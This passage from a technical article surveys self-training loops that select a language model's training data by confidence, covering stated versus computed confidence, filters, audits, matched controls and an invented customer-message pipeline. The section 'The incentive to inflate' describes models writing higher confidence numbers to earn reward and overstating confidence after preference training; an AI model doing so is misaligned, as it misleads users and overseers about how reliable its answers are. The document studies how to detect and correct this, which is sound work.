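If a model would always write 99% after a given wrong answer, its loss is 0.98, compared with 0.0025 if it would always write 5%. Training with this loss lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108. The loss doesn't reward better answers, but training can still change them because the same parameters produce both the answers and the stated confidence. The method also requires knowing which answers are right. A pipeline that trains a model on answers it gave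 with high stated confidence can also change the confidence it states, but without that information.

### A filter that removed the low numbers

The Gemma experiment shows that selection can ruin stated confidence in a single round. The researcher preregistered the plan, including a stopping rule. Each training example contained a trivia question, Gemma's most common answer out of ten attempts, and a confidence target based on how many of the ten were correct.

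The planned filter kept an example only if its most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed all 729 examples with a 5% target, because none of their sampled answers were correct. Of the remaining examples, 87% had a 95% target.

The table gives the results on 1,000 other trivia questions.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy (%) | Answers with near-maximum confidence (%) |
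|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2 | 97.7 |
| Trained with the filter (registered plan) | 0.509 | 49.6 | 98.4 |
| Trained without the filter (exploratory) | 0.774 | 49.7 | 49.8 |

Under the registered rule, the project should have stopped after the first result. The researcher then trained on all 2,000 examples, which was not part of the plan. A control run with the same questions and answers but shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501. The improvement therefore came from matching the right target to each question, and the control is good evidence that training can change what a model states about its answers without changing the answers in the training data.

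The fine-tuned model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.701 for token entropy, a computed score. The comparison is imperfect because the entropy figure is for the original model's answers, and the fine-tuned model gave different and less accurate ones. The exploratory result also comes from one model and one random seed. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.616.

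The improved model had, in effect, two levels of confidence. It wrote 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494, of which 22.3% were right. Any threshold between those values selects the same answers. The stated confidence is useful as a filter, since right answers pass about 3.4 times as often as wrong ones, but a developer can't get a smaller, cleaner set by raising the threshold.

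The filter in this experiment used correct answers, not the model's confidence. The "self-consistency" targets also used correct answers, despite their name, because they were based on counts of correct samples. A confidence filter could still cause the same failure. If a pipeline keeps only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% and leaves the number in the training text, the next model never trains on a number below 80%. It may then write high numbers after every answer, and the filter would stop rejecting anything. Removing the number from the training text would avoid this direct effect.

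### Carrying examples forward in the prompt

A loop can also select by confidence without changing the model's parameters. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* (ICML 2026) tests such a loop with Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B. Each round's prompt included the examples on which the model had been most confident in one version, and the examples it had got right in the other. After four rounds, there was no statistically significant difference between the two versions in accuracy, calibration, confidence on wrong answers or how often the models declined to answer.

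*Cheap When Confident*, which appears to describe the same loop, reports a p-value above 0.3 from McNemar's test on 40 questions. The test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if the same version got all of these right, there would have to be at least six for significance at the usual 5% level, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the other version got three right, the better version would need twelve, a net difference of 22.5 points. By comparison, five rounds of actual training moved average confidence by only about 5 points in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues.

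The two versions may also have used many of the same examples. Claude's most confident answers were mostly right, so choosing by confidence would often pick the same examples as choosing by correctness. The study makes a very large effect of in-context selection unlikely for these two models, but it can't show that the choice of selector makes no difference. Since no weights changed, it is also weak evidence about loops that retrain the model.

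Claude and Pixtral had nearly the same accuracy, but average confidence on wrong answers was 0.70 for Claude and 0.94 for Pixtral. Prompts containing verified correct examples did not reduce this confidence. The difference between the models was much larger than any effect of the selection rule.

### Selecting from both ends of the scale

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a number the model states to choose training data. Its method, RLMF, trains a model to state a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer, rather than how often it is correct. A model that answers "Euphrates" every time and states 100% confidence meets this goal perfectly, even if the answer is wrong.

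Before the reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question in words that convey its uncertainty. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well those words match its internal confidence. The researchers train on the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The score is the model's stated judgement of how well it expressed its confidence, not of whether its answer is right.

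The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. A match of 1 would mean that stated confidence always agrees with consistency.

| Training examples | Match with consistency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.54 | 55 |
| Random selection | 0.76 | 23 |
| Examples with the worst measured match | 0.72 | 36 |
| Highest and lowest self-scores | 0.83 | 57 |

This is the best evidence that a stated score can choose useful training data. The selection included both high scores and low ones that a simple confidence filter would have removed. The random selection is a weak control because it cut accuracy by 32 points even though the reward included accuracy, which suggests something else went wrong in that run. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-scoring also gave a better match than choosing the worst examples (0.84 against 0.79), but accuracy was the same.

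RLMF selects its data once, so this is not a feedback loop over rounds. Stated judgements do play a continuing part during training. For each response, the model predicts how well its confidence scores match its consistency, and the researchers measure the actual match. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measurement, then

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

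When a response's match is above average, training multiplies that part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$. An inflated prediction lowers $Z$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. Liu and colleagues report that self-assessment kept improving during training, without the decline others have seen with intrinsic rewards. But their reward also used correct answers, so this stability is weak evidence about loops without labels.

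### Weighting a model's judgement of its own work

*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much tighter feedback loop. In its system, COSE, one model writes problems, checks whether they are valid, solves them and judges the solutions. Training updates only the writing and solving roles, but all four roles share the same parameters, so each update can also change the judge.

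COSE computes confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the check and in the judgement. If a token's possible values have entropy $H$ and the vocabulary has $|\mathcal V|$ tokens, its confidence is

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log|\mathcal V|}$$

and COSE averages this over the whole text. The weight of a solution in training is then

$$w = \operatorname{clip}(v\,c_V\,c_J,\ 0.1,\ 1)$$

where $v$ is the quality score that the model gives the problem, $c_V$ is its confidence in that check and $c_J$ its confidence in the judgement. Doubtful feedback keeps at least a tenth of the full weight. Later rounds reuse problems more often if the check was confident and the model solves them about half the time.

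The paper calls only $c_V$ and $c_J$ confidence, but the reward for a solution is the correctness score that the judge gives it. If the judge writes that score as a number, it is close to stated confidence in the model's own answer. The score may also matter more than the computed weights. Qwen3, one of the models the researchers trained, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so even a token with two equally likely options gets a confidence of 0.94. In the paper's worked example of an uncertain judgement, $c_J$ is 0.31, which would require tokens to be, on average, about as uncertain as an even choice among nearly 4,000 options. The computed confidence in ordinary feedback is probably close to 1, so $v$ would account for most of the differences in weight.

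Wei and colleagues report that COSE improved four models, and that removing the confidence weights lowered Qwen3-0.6B's maths score from 79.6 to 69.3. The same model supposedly rose from 30% to 83% on GPQA and from 44% to 95% on MMLU. Such scores would be extraordinary for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and without independent replication they are poor evidence for any part of the method. During training, some models improved quickly, then levelled off or fluctuated, especially in maths. The researchers warn that repeated training on confident mistakes may reinforce those mistakes.

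### The incentive to inflate

If a model earns more reward for stating higher confidence, it can increase its reward by writing a higher number after every answer. This takes only a few changed tokens, whereas raising computed confidence requires changing the probabilities of the answers themselves.

Selection can have the same effect without an explicit reward. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in six of every ten answers and 60% in the other four, whether or not they are right. A threshold of 80% keeps only the answers given 90% confidence. If the training text includes the stated confidence, the next model will state 90% confidence more often, and more of its answers will pass without being more accurate. This follows from the earlier algebra of selection.

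A reward that uses correct answers, such as RLCR's, can remove the incentive, but rewards based on human preferences can strengthen it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training on human preferences leads models to overstate their confidence, and that the reward models it uses are biased towards responses that express high confidence.

None of these experiments measured confidence inflation in a loop that selects its training data by stated confidence. The Gemma study filtered on correct answers, the geometry loop did no training, RLMF selected its data only once, and COSE used computed confidence weights rather than stated ones. A direct test would run several rounds of training on answers whose stated confidence exceeds a threshold. One version would leave the stated confidence in the training text, another would delete it, and a control would train on a random selection of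 the same size.

### What carries over from computed confidence

The basic arithmetic of filtering applies to any score, whether the model writes it or a researcher computes it. The statistical corrections for evaluation also apply, and Gligorić and colleagues have used them with confidence scores stated by the model. Ties, where the model writes the same value for several items, are convenient because each value can define a group for sampling.

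The theorems and measurements about sharpening don't carry over directly to stated confidence. The formulas of He and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues describe how the probability of an answer grows when training rewards agreement or probability. They don't predict the number the model will write as its confidence, which can rise while the probability of the answer stays the same. Sumit and colleagues measured the 5-point drift from the probabilities of option letters, and the same model's stated confidence might have drifted more, less or in the other direction. A developer also can't use the collapse times for intrinsic rewards to predict how long a loop based on stated confidence would last.

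A developer who sees only text can't use temperature scaling, because there are no probabilities to rescale. The developer can instead replace each written confidence with the measured accuracy of labelled answers given that confidence, so the fine-tuned Gemma's 95% becomes 77%. This corrects the calibration of the two groups, but it can't identify which 114 of the 498 answers given 95% confidence are wrong.

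## How to detect the loop and correct it in a running pipeline

A team running a pipeline sees every confidence score but knows the correct answer for very few examples. From these, it has to work out whether the answers that pass its filter are getting worse. The metrics teams usually watch are poor indicators of this.

Overall accuracy counts every answer equally, but a filtered pipeline trains only on the answers the selector keeps. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point while mistakes among the most confident fifth of answers rose by 50%.

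Raw expected calibration error (ECE) can also miss the problem. Before their main runs, Sumit and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest change in ECE that would count. In two of the three runs, the ECE of their already overconfident model changed by less than that, so the test was inconclusive.

ECE also averages over different kinds of answers, so a small group of badly miscalibrated ones barely changes it. An audit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found 510 answers with an average confidence of 0.92, of which six were right. Nearly all of them were 1,024 tokens long, presumably because the model had hit its length limit. If such answers made up 3% of a model's output, they would add at most 2.7 points to ECE, but many would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9.

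Precision in the selected set is closer to what the team needs, but it can stay the same while the filter weakens. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and the selector keeps 500 answers, of which 450 are right. Some rounds later the model gets 750 right, and the selector again keeps 500 with 450 right. Precision is still 90%, but right answers now pass the filter only 3 times as often as wrong ones, down from 3.9 times. The team can see this only by checking the rejected answers, whose accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%.

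A loop that chooses between versions of a model can also appear to make progress when the model isn't improving. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) analyses a loop that adopts a new version whenever it beats the current one on a fixed development set. Even if no version is better, the development score rises because the loop keeps the luckiest result. With 20 proposals and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the false gain averages about 3.8 points. The paper recommends estimating this gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot improve the model.

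### What to record and label

A team can detect the loop with four routine steps:

1. For every item, log the confidence score, how the pipeline obtained it, the version of the selector, and the item's inclusion probability. For stated confidence, also log the exact wording of the request.
2. In every round, draw an audit sample at random from all the items, whatever the model's confidence, and have people label it without seeing the model's answers.
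3. Use the audit sample to measure precision above a fixed threshold, precision in a fixed share of the most confident answers, and accuracy among the rejected items.
4. Run a matched control, which trains on the same number of items chosen at random.

The audit sample must stay out of training, and the team must not use it to choose thresholds or model versions. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets out similar conditions for systems that search for relevant items. The team must declare how it will draw the sample, fix the rule for judging the result before anyone sees the labels, and keep the sample separate from the data used to design the system. Under these conditions, the team can still use ad hoc methods to build the system.

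Separate data are not always enough. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out that the audit's errors must also average to zero for whichever system the loop selects. A language model that grades the audit could violate this condition if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

Teams may also be tempted to drop awkward items after a round has begun. *MMLA* (2026) lists this among the dangerous circular loops and recommends the clinical-trial practice of reporting results for every item originally assigned, including those later dropped.

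### How many labels an audit needs

To detect a fall in precision from $p_1$ to $p_2$ between two rounds, with 80% power at the 5% level, each round needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labels. A power of 80% means that the audit detects a real fall of this size four times out of five.

| Change to detect | Labels per round |
|---|---|
| Precision above the threshold falls from 90% to 80% | about 200 |
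| Precision above the threshold falls from 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| The same 5-point fall, when annotators make mistakes on 5% of items | about 1,050 |
| The same 5-point fall, testing five later rounds against the first | about 1,020 |
| Accuracy among rejected items rises from 50% to 60% | about 390 |

The row for five later rounds uses a stricter significance level of 1%, because five tests at 5% would raise too many false alarms. If precision falls steadily, a team can detect a total fall of 5 points by fitting a trend across six rounds, with only about 490 labels a round. A team that labels 200 accepted items a round would miss a fall in precision from 90% to 85% about two times in three.

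The precision figures are based only on audit items above the threshold. If half of all items are above it, the team needs a plain random sample of about 1,360 items to get 680 above the threshold. It can label fewer items by sampling those above and below the threshold separately, as long as it records the sampling probabilities and uses them to weight the overall estimates.

Reusing the same questions in every round makes auditing less work, because people need to write the correct answers only once. Sumit and colleagues tested every version of their model on the same questions and compared the versions question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty. But a team that sees the same test every round may gradually tune the pipeline to it.

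### What the matched control adds

An audit can show that precision has fallen, but it takes the matched control to show whether selection caused the fall.

*SGM* (2025) contains a useful example, although it selects among learning rates, not by confidence. In each round, copies of an image classifier start from the same state and train with the same budget and random seed, but with different learning rates. In the first round, the chosen copy classified 1,535 more audit images correctly than the original model. A control that simply continued training gained 435, so the choice added 1,100. In the second round, the chosen copy gained only five images over its predecessor while the control lost 88, so the choice still added 93, which a comparison with the predecessor alone would have missed. The study gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

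The control also has to run more than once. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of benchmark audits, reports confidence intervals that account for the sampling of items but generally not for variation between training runs. Sumit and colleagues ran into this variation when they screened remedies for their loop. A remedy passed if it raised AUROC by at least 0.03 over the standard loop and lowered accuracy by no more than one point. Training for a single pass met this standard in one run but not on the average of three, while focal loss met it both times. Judging by the variation between their control runs, a team would need about five runs of each version to reliably detect a difference in calibration drift as large as the one they found between confident and random selection.

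A team could also test its audit by adding labels it knows are wrong to one training run and checking whether the audit detects them. *CleanScore* does something similar for contamination by deliberately training models on test items and then measuring how much of the contamination its usual audit misses.

Taken together, the audit and the control suggest which correction to try first.

| Result | Likely cause | First correction to try |
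|---|---|---|
| Precision falls above the threshold but not in the most confident half | Confidence has risen overall | Recalibrate, or keep a fixed share of answers |
| Precision falls in the most confident half, but not in the control | Selection is damaging the ranking | Change the selector |
| Precision falls in the most confident half, and in the control | Repeated training is damaging the ranking | Change the training step or add correct labels |
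| Precision holds, but accuracy among rejected items rises | The filter is discarding more right answers | Admit some rejected items |

### Repairing the level of confidence

Recalibration is the easiest correction. A team can fit a new temperature on part of the audit sample, or use one of the label-free methods described earlier. A threshold of 0.9 then means roughly what it did before, so the selected set no longer grows just because the model's confidence scores have risen overall. Keeping a fixed share of the answers has much the same effect and requires no fitting.

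Neither method removes a confident mistake that ranks among the best answers. Sumit and colleagues tested recalibration on models that had already finished five rounds, so their results don't show what happens when a pipeline recalibrates before each selection.

### Ignoring tokens the model already expects

A team can also change the training step so that it sharpens the model less. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observe that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. They proposed truncated cross-entropy, one of the remedies that Sumit and colleagues later tested, as a way to skip tokens that probably came from the model:

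$$\mathrm{TCE}(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct next token in the training text, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.9.

They explain the idea with a normal distribution that loses variance each round because sampling favours its centre. Fitting the next distribution only to values more than $a$ standard deviations from the mean multiplies the variance by

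$$\eta(a) = 1 + \frac{a\,\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If sampling removes 10% of the variance, leaving out the 10% of values nearest the mean puts almost exactly that much back. The balance is delicate. In their simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the collapse, while a threshold of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

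The researchers tested the method on language models with about a billion parameters over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a new portion of human text. After the last stage, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Wikipedia text averaged 61.1% across three benchmarks with truncated cross-entropy and 59.4% with the ordinary loss. But the version with truncated cross-entropy was already ahead by about the same margin when both had trained only on human text, so this gain may have little to do with collapse.

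A test of facts from the oldest training data gives better evidence of protection. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues measured how long the model took to fall below 75% on this test. They report in the abstract that the new loss lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but 1.7 times as much in the conclusion.

Truncated cross-entropy needs no labels or extra model, but it doesn't stop a model from learning its own mistakes. In the Euphrates example, the loss would skip "rates" and still train on "Euph", the token that makes the answer wrong. The experiments used no confidence filter and included new human text at every stage, so they don't show how well the method would protect a loop that filters by confidence and gets no new human text.

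### Separating the selector from the model

If selection is damaging the ranking, a team can use a selector that doesn't change with the model, most simply a frozen copy of the original model. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, training stayed stable with labels from a frozen model but collapsed when the labels were updated during training. A frozen selector needs extra memory or a labelling pass before training, and it keeps all of the original model's mistakes. It can also become less useful as the model improves, because it may reject correct answers to which the original model gives a low probability.

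An ensemble takes a different approach and looks for disagreement between several models. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, a study first released in 2023, applied it to classifiers whose few labelled examples were unrepresentative of the rest. They attached five small linear classifiers, called heads, to one neural network. Training rewards the heads for fitting the labelled examples and for disagreeing on the unlabelled ones. If they still agree on an example despite this pressure, its label is probably safe. The confidence score is

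$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m \neq k} h_m(x)^\top h_k(x)$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $h_m(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from head $m$. With two classes and five heads that all give 90% to the same class, the score is 0.82. If one head gives 90% to the other class instead, the score falls to 0.56, and the example no longer passes a threshold of 0.8.

The table compares this score with the network's ordinary class probabilities on four of the 13 datasets, at a fixed threshold of 0.8. Both are computed measures of confidence.

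| Dataset | Accuracy without pseudo-labels (%) | With ordinary confidence (%) | With ensemble agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 69.5 | 59.5 | 71.4 |
| Phishing | 67.4 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Digits | 75.7 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| Dry beans | 64.6 | 65.6 | 61.6 |

The ensemble did better than ordinary confidence on most of the 13 datasets. Its largest gains came where ordinary confidence had made the classifier worse than one trained without pseudo-labels, which happened on only four datasets. Results on Mushrooms also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points over nine runs. When the labelled examples were a random sample, the two scores performed about equally well.

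The procedure repeats labelling and retraining several times, so it does test a loop. Five linear heads add almost no computation, but they all use the same internal representation. If two classes look alike in it, the heads may all predict the wrong one. The classifier also kept its correctly labelled examples in every round, whereas a language model training only on its own answers has no such examples.

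### An ensemble of language models

Tan and colleagues use an ensemble to break the loop in self-rewarding reinforcement learning. Their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), starts with several copies of one model, usually two, and works as follows:

1. Each copy gets its own share of the training questions to learn from, so the copies gradually become different.
2. All the copies answer every question. With two copies, each writes eight answers, and the method pools all 16.
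3. The method finds the majority answer in the pool and estimates the ensemble's confidence in it, $\alpha$, from the votes and the token probabilities.
4. Each answer earns the reward

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{share}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{majority}}$$

where $r_{\text{share}}$ and $r_{\text{majority}}$ are the frequency and majority-vote rewards described earlier, calculated over the whole pool.

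5. The method leaves some answers out of the update. It keeps fewer majority answers when $\alpha$ is low, so a doubtful majority has less influence.
6. After training, the researchers merge the copies into a single model.

Suppose the correct answer is "Tigris". One copy answers "Euphrates" 60% of the time and "Tigris" 40%, and the other answers "Euphrates" 30% and "Tigris" 70%. Pooling their votes gives "Tigris" 55%, which corrects the first copy's error. If both copies favour "Euphrates" by 60 to 40, pooling leaves the error in place. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the wrong answer gets 0.84 and the right one gets 0.16.

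The main test trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and measured it on six sets of competition mathematics.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote, one model | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding, the best self-rewarding baseline | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

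Tan and colleagues report that RLER is 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding baseline and within 3.6% of training with correct answers. These are relative figures, equal to differences of 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. RLER also loses less variety than the other self-rewarding methods, but it solves fewer problems than the untrained model when both get eight attempts per problem.

The gap is much wider on the researchers' own arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 71.5% with four copies, 60.4% with the best baseline and 93.2% with correct answers. Random rewards produced no improvement on these problems, so the gains depended on what the rewards measured. On a broad test of professional and academic knowledge, RLER beat the best baseline by only 0.3 points.

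Pooling the votes produced most of the benefit. On the arithmetic problems, majority voting scored 57.4% with one model and 67.6% with an ensemble. The mixed reward and the choice of answers added the remaining 3.9 points. A team could therefore get much of the improvement with a far simpler method than full RLER.

The ensemble's advantage may not last. At the start of training on the DAPO problems, the pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy. The difference rose to 4.9 points, then fell to 2.1 by the end. When the pooled majority is wrong, the rewards for the answers RLER uses are still off by an average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies start from the same model, and voting can't correct the mistakes they all share.

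With two copies of the model, RLER needs about twice as much memory as training one. Tan and colleagues estimate that it takes slightly less computation than training one model on the same number of answers, because it leaves some answers out of the update. They also report steady improvement as they increased the training data from about 8,000 examples to a million. Because RLER updates its rewards throughout training, this result tests a running loop rather than a single selection before training.

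### Letting rejected items back in

A confidence filter keeps hard questions out of the training set. A team can add some of them back by admitting a random share of the rejected items, and can restore the original mix of questions by giving these items extra weight.

The model in the earlier example gave 800 confident answers (90% right) and 200 unconfident ones (40% right). The table shows what happens when the selector also admits a random tenth of the unconfident answers.

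| Training set | Share of training weight on right labels |
|---|---|
| Confident answers only | 90% |
| Plus 20 random unconfident answers | 88.8% |
| The same, with the 20 counted ten times each | 80% |
| The same weights, with people labelling the 20 | 92% |

Inverse-probability weights correct an estimate when the labels come from people. Applying them to pseudo-labels, which come from the model, undoes the confidence filter and leaves the training set as inaccurate as the model's unfiltered answers.

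People can fix this with modest effort by labeling the 20 admitted items. Large weights also make training noisier, because a few items then dominate. The 820 weighted items carry about as much information as 357 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula.

All four training sets still contain the 80 confident mistakes. People would also have to check some of the accepted answers to find these mistakes. Researchers have tested random mixing mainly for evaluation and one-off labelling, so its long-run effect on a confidence-filtered training loop is still unclear.

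### Checking answers against something outside the model

Recalibration and reweighting only adjust the model's existing outputs. Outside checks, such as running code, comparing answers with an answer key or asking people, can show that a confident answer is wrong.

Yi, Liu and colleagues examine how far this can go in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, a model estimates the coefficients $\theta^\star$ of a linear equation. Each round, it generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each example, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example $(x, y)$ if

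$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's $\theta_c$. They prove that, under a suitable retraining procedure,

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\,\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}$$

Here $\rho$ is below 1, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples per coefficient in round $j$, counting from 0. The influence of the starting model decays exponentially. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the coefficients the verifier treats as correct, including any errors in them. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same coefficients.

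A bad verifier can look good for several rounds. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 8. If each round closes 30% of the remaining gap between the model and the verifier, the model's next five estimates are 8.9, 9.5, 10.0, 10.3 and 10.5. The model is almost exactly right after three rounds, then gets worse as its estimate converges to 11.

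In a 60-round simulation by Yi and colleagues, the model converged to the biased verifier's values. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a separate verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator performed nearly as well as one trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. In a 15-round test on news summaries, the model also improved early on, but the verifier compared each summary with the true reference, which a pipeline without labels doesn't have.

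A model may learn little from even a perfect check if the model's answers hardly vary. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) extends the regression theory to a verifier that knows the true answers and accepts any response close enough to them. When the model's errors are large compared with the random variation in its responses, most of the responses that pass are to questions the model already handles well. Stricter checking can also backfire if training updates only some of the model's parameters, because too few examples pass.

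The loop also needs more outside checks per round as it continues. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, show that a loop that keeps the same number $n_0$ of verified examples in every round has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best result by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, however many rounds it runs. The errors of early rounds fade, but those of the latest round don't, so later rounds need more data. In one case that they solve exactly, the best plan can be to double the number each round. With 6,200 verified examples over five rounds, the first round would use 200 and the last 3,200. This is practical if a program does the checking, but much less so if people do.

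### The procedure in a small pipeline

In an invented example, a company uses a small model to sort 10,000 customer messages a month by topic. Each month's model trains on the messages that the previous month's model sorted with a computed confidence of at least 0.9, using the topics that model assigned as labels. As a monthly audit, people label a random 1,360 messages without seeing the model's answers. Before the first audit, the team writes down that it will stop retraining if precision on messages that meet the threshold drops below 85%.

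| Audit result | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages above the threshold | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Precision above the threshold | 90% | 84% |
| Precision in the 5,000 most confident | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy among rejected messages | 50% | 37% |

Precision is now below the limit, so the team pauses retraining. Part of the fall comes from the model's higher overall confidence, which lets 2,000 more messages through. The team goes back to keeping the 5,000 messages with the highest confidence, which raises precision from 84% to 86%. The remaining drop, from 90% to 86%, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the ranking had not changed.

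To find the cause, the team repeats the training from month 1 five times with the filter and, as a control, five times with the same number of randomly chosen messages. The team scores all ten models with the existing audit labels, which give each message's correct topic. The filtered models are right on an average of 86% of their 5,000 most confident messages, and the control models on 89%. Selection therefore appears to have caused most of the drop.

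The team then compares two other selectors on the labelled messages, which requires no retraining. When it selects the 5,000 messages by the original model's confidence, 88% of the current model's labels are right. When it selects them by how strongly the current model and a separately trained one agree, 91% are right, so it adopts the agreement rule. Because the team chose the better of two results on this sample, 91% may be slightly too high, and it will check the figure on new messages in month 4.

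At 91% precision, the selected set still contains about 450 mistakes. The audit sample includes 61 of them, and in 25 of these a customer wants to cancel an order but both models label the message as a return. Neither recalibration nor reweighting would correct this, and both models will keep giving the same wrong label. The team has people label 300 more messages about cancellations and returns and adds these to the training set, but keeps the audit messages out. It resumes retraining in month 4 with a new audit sample and reports precision on cancellations separately.
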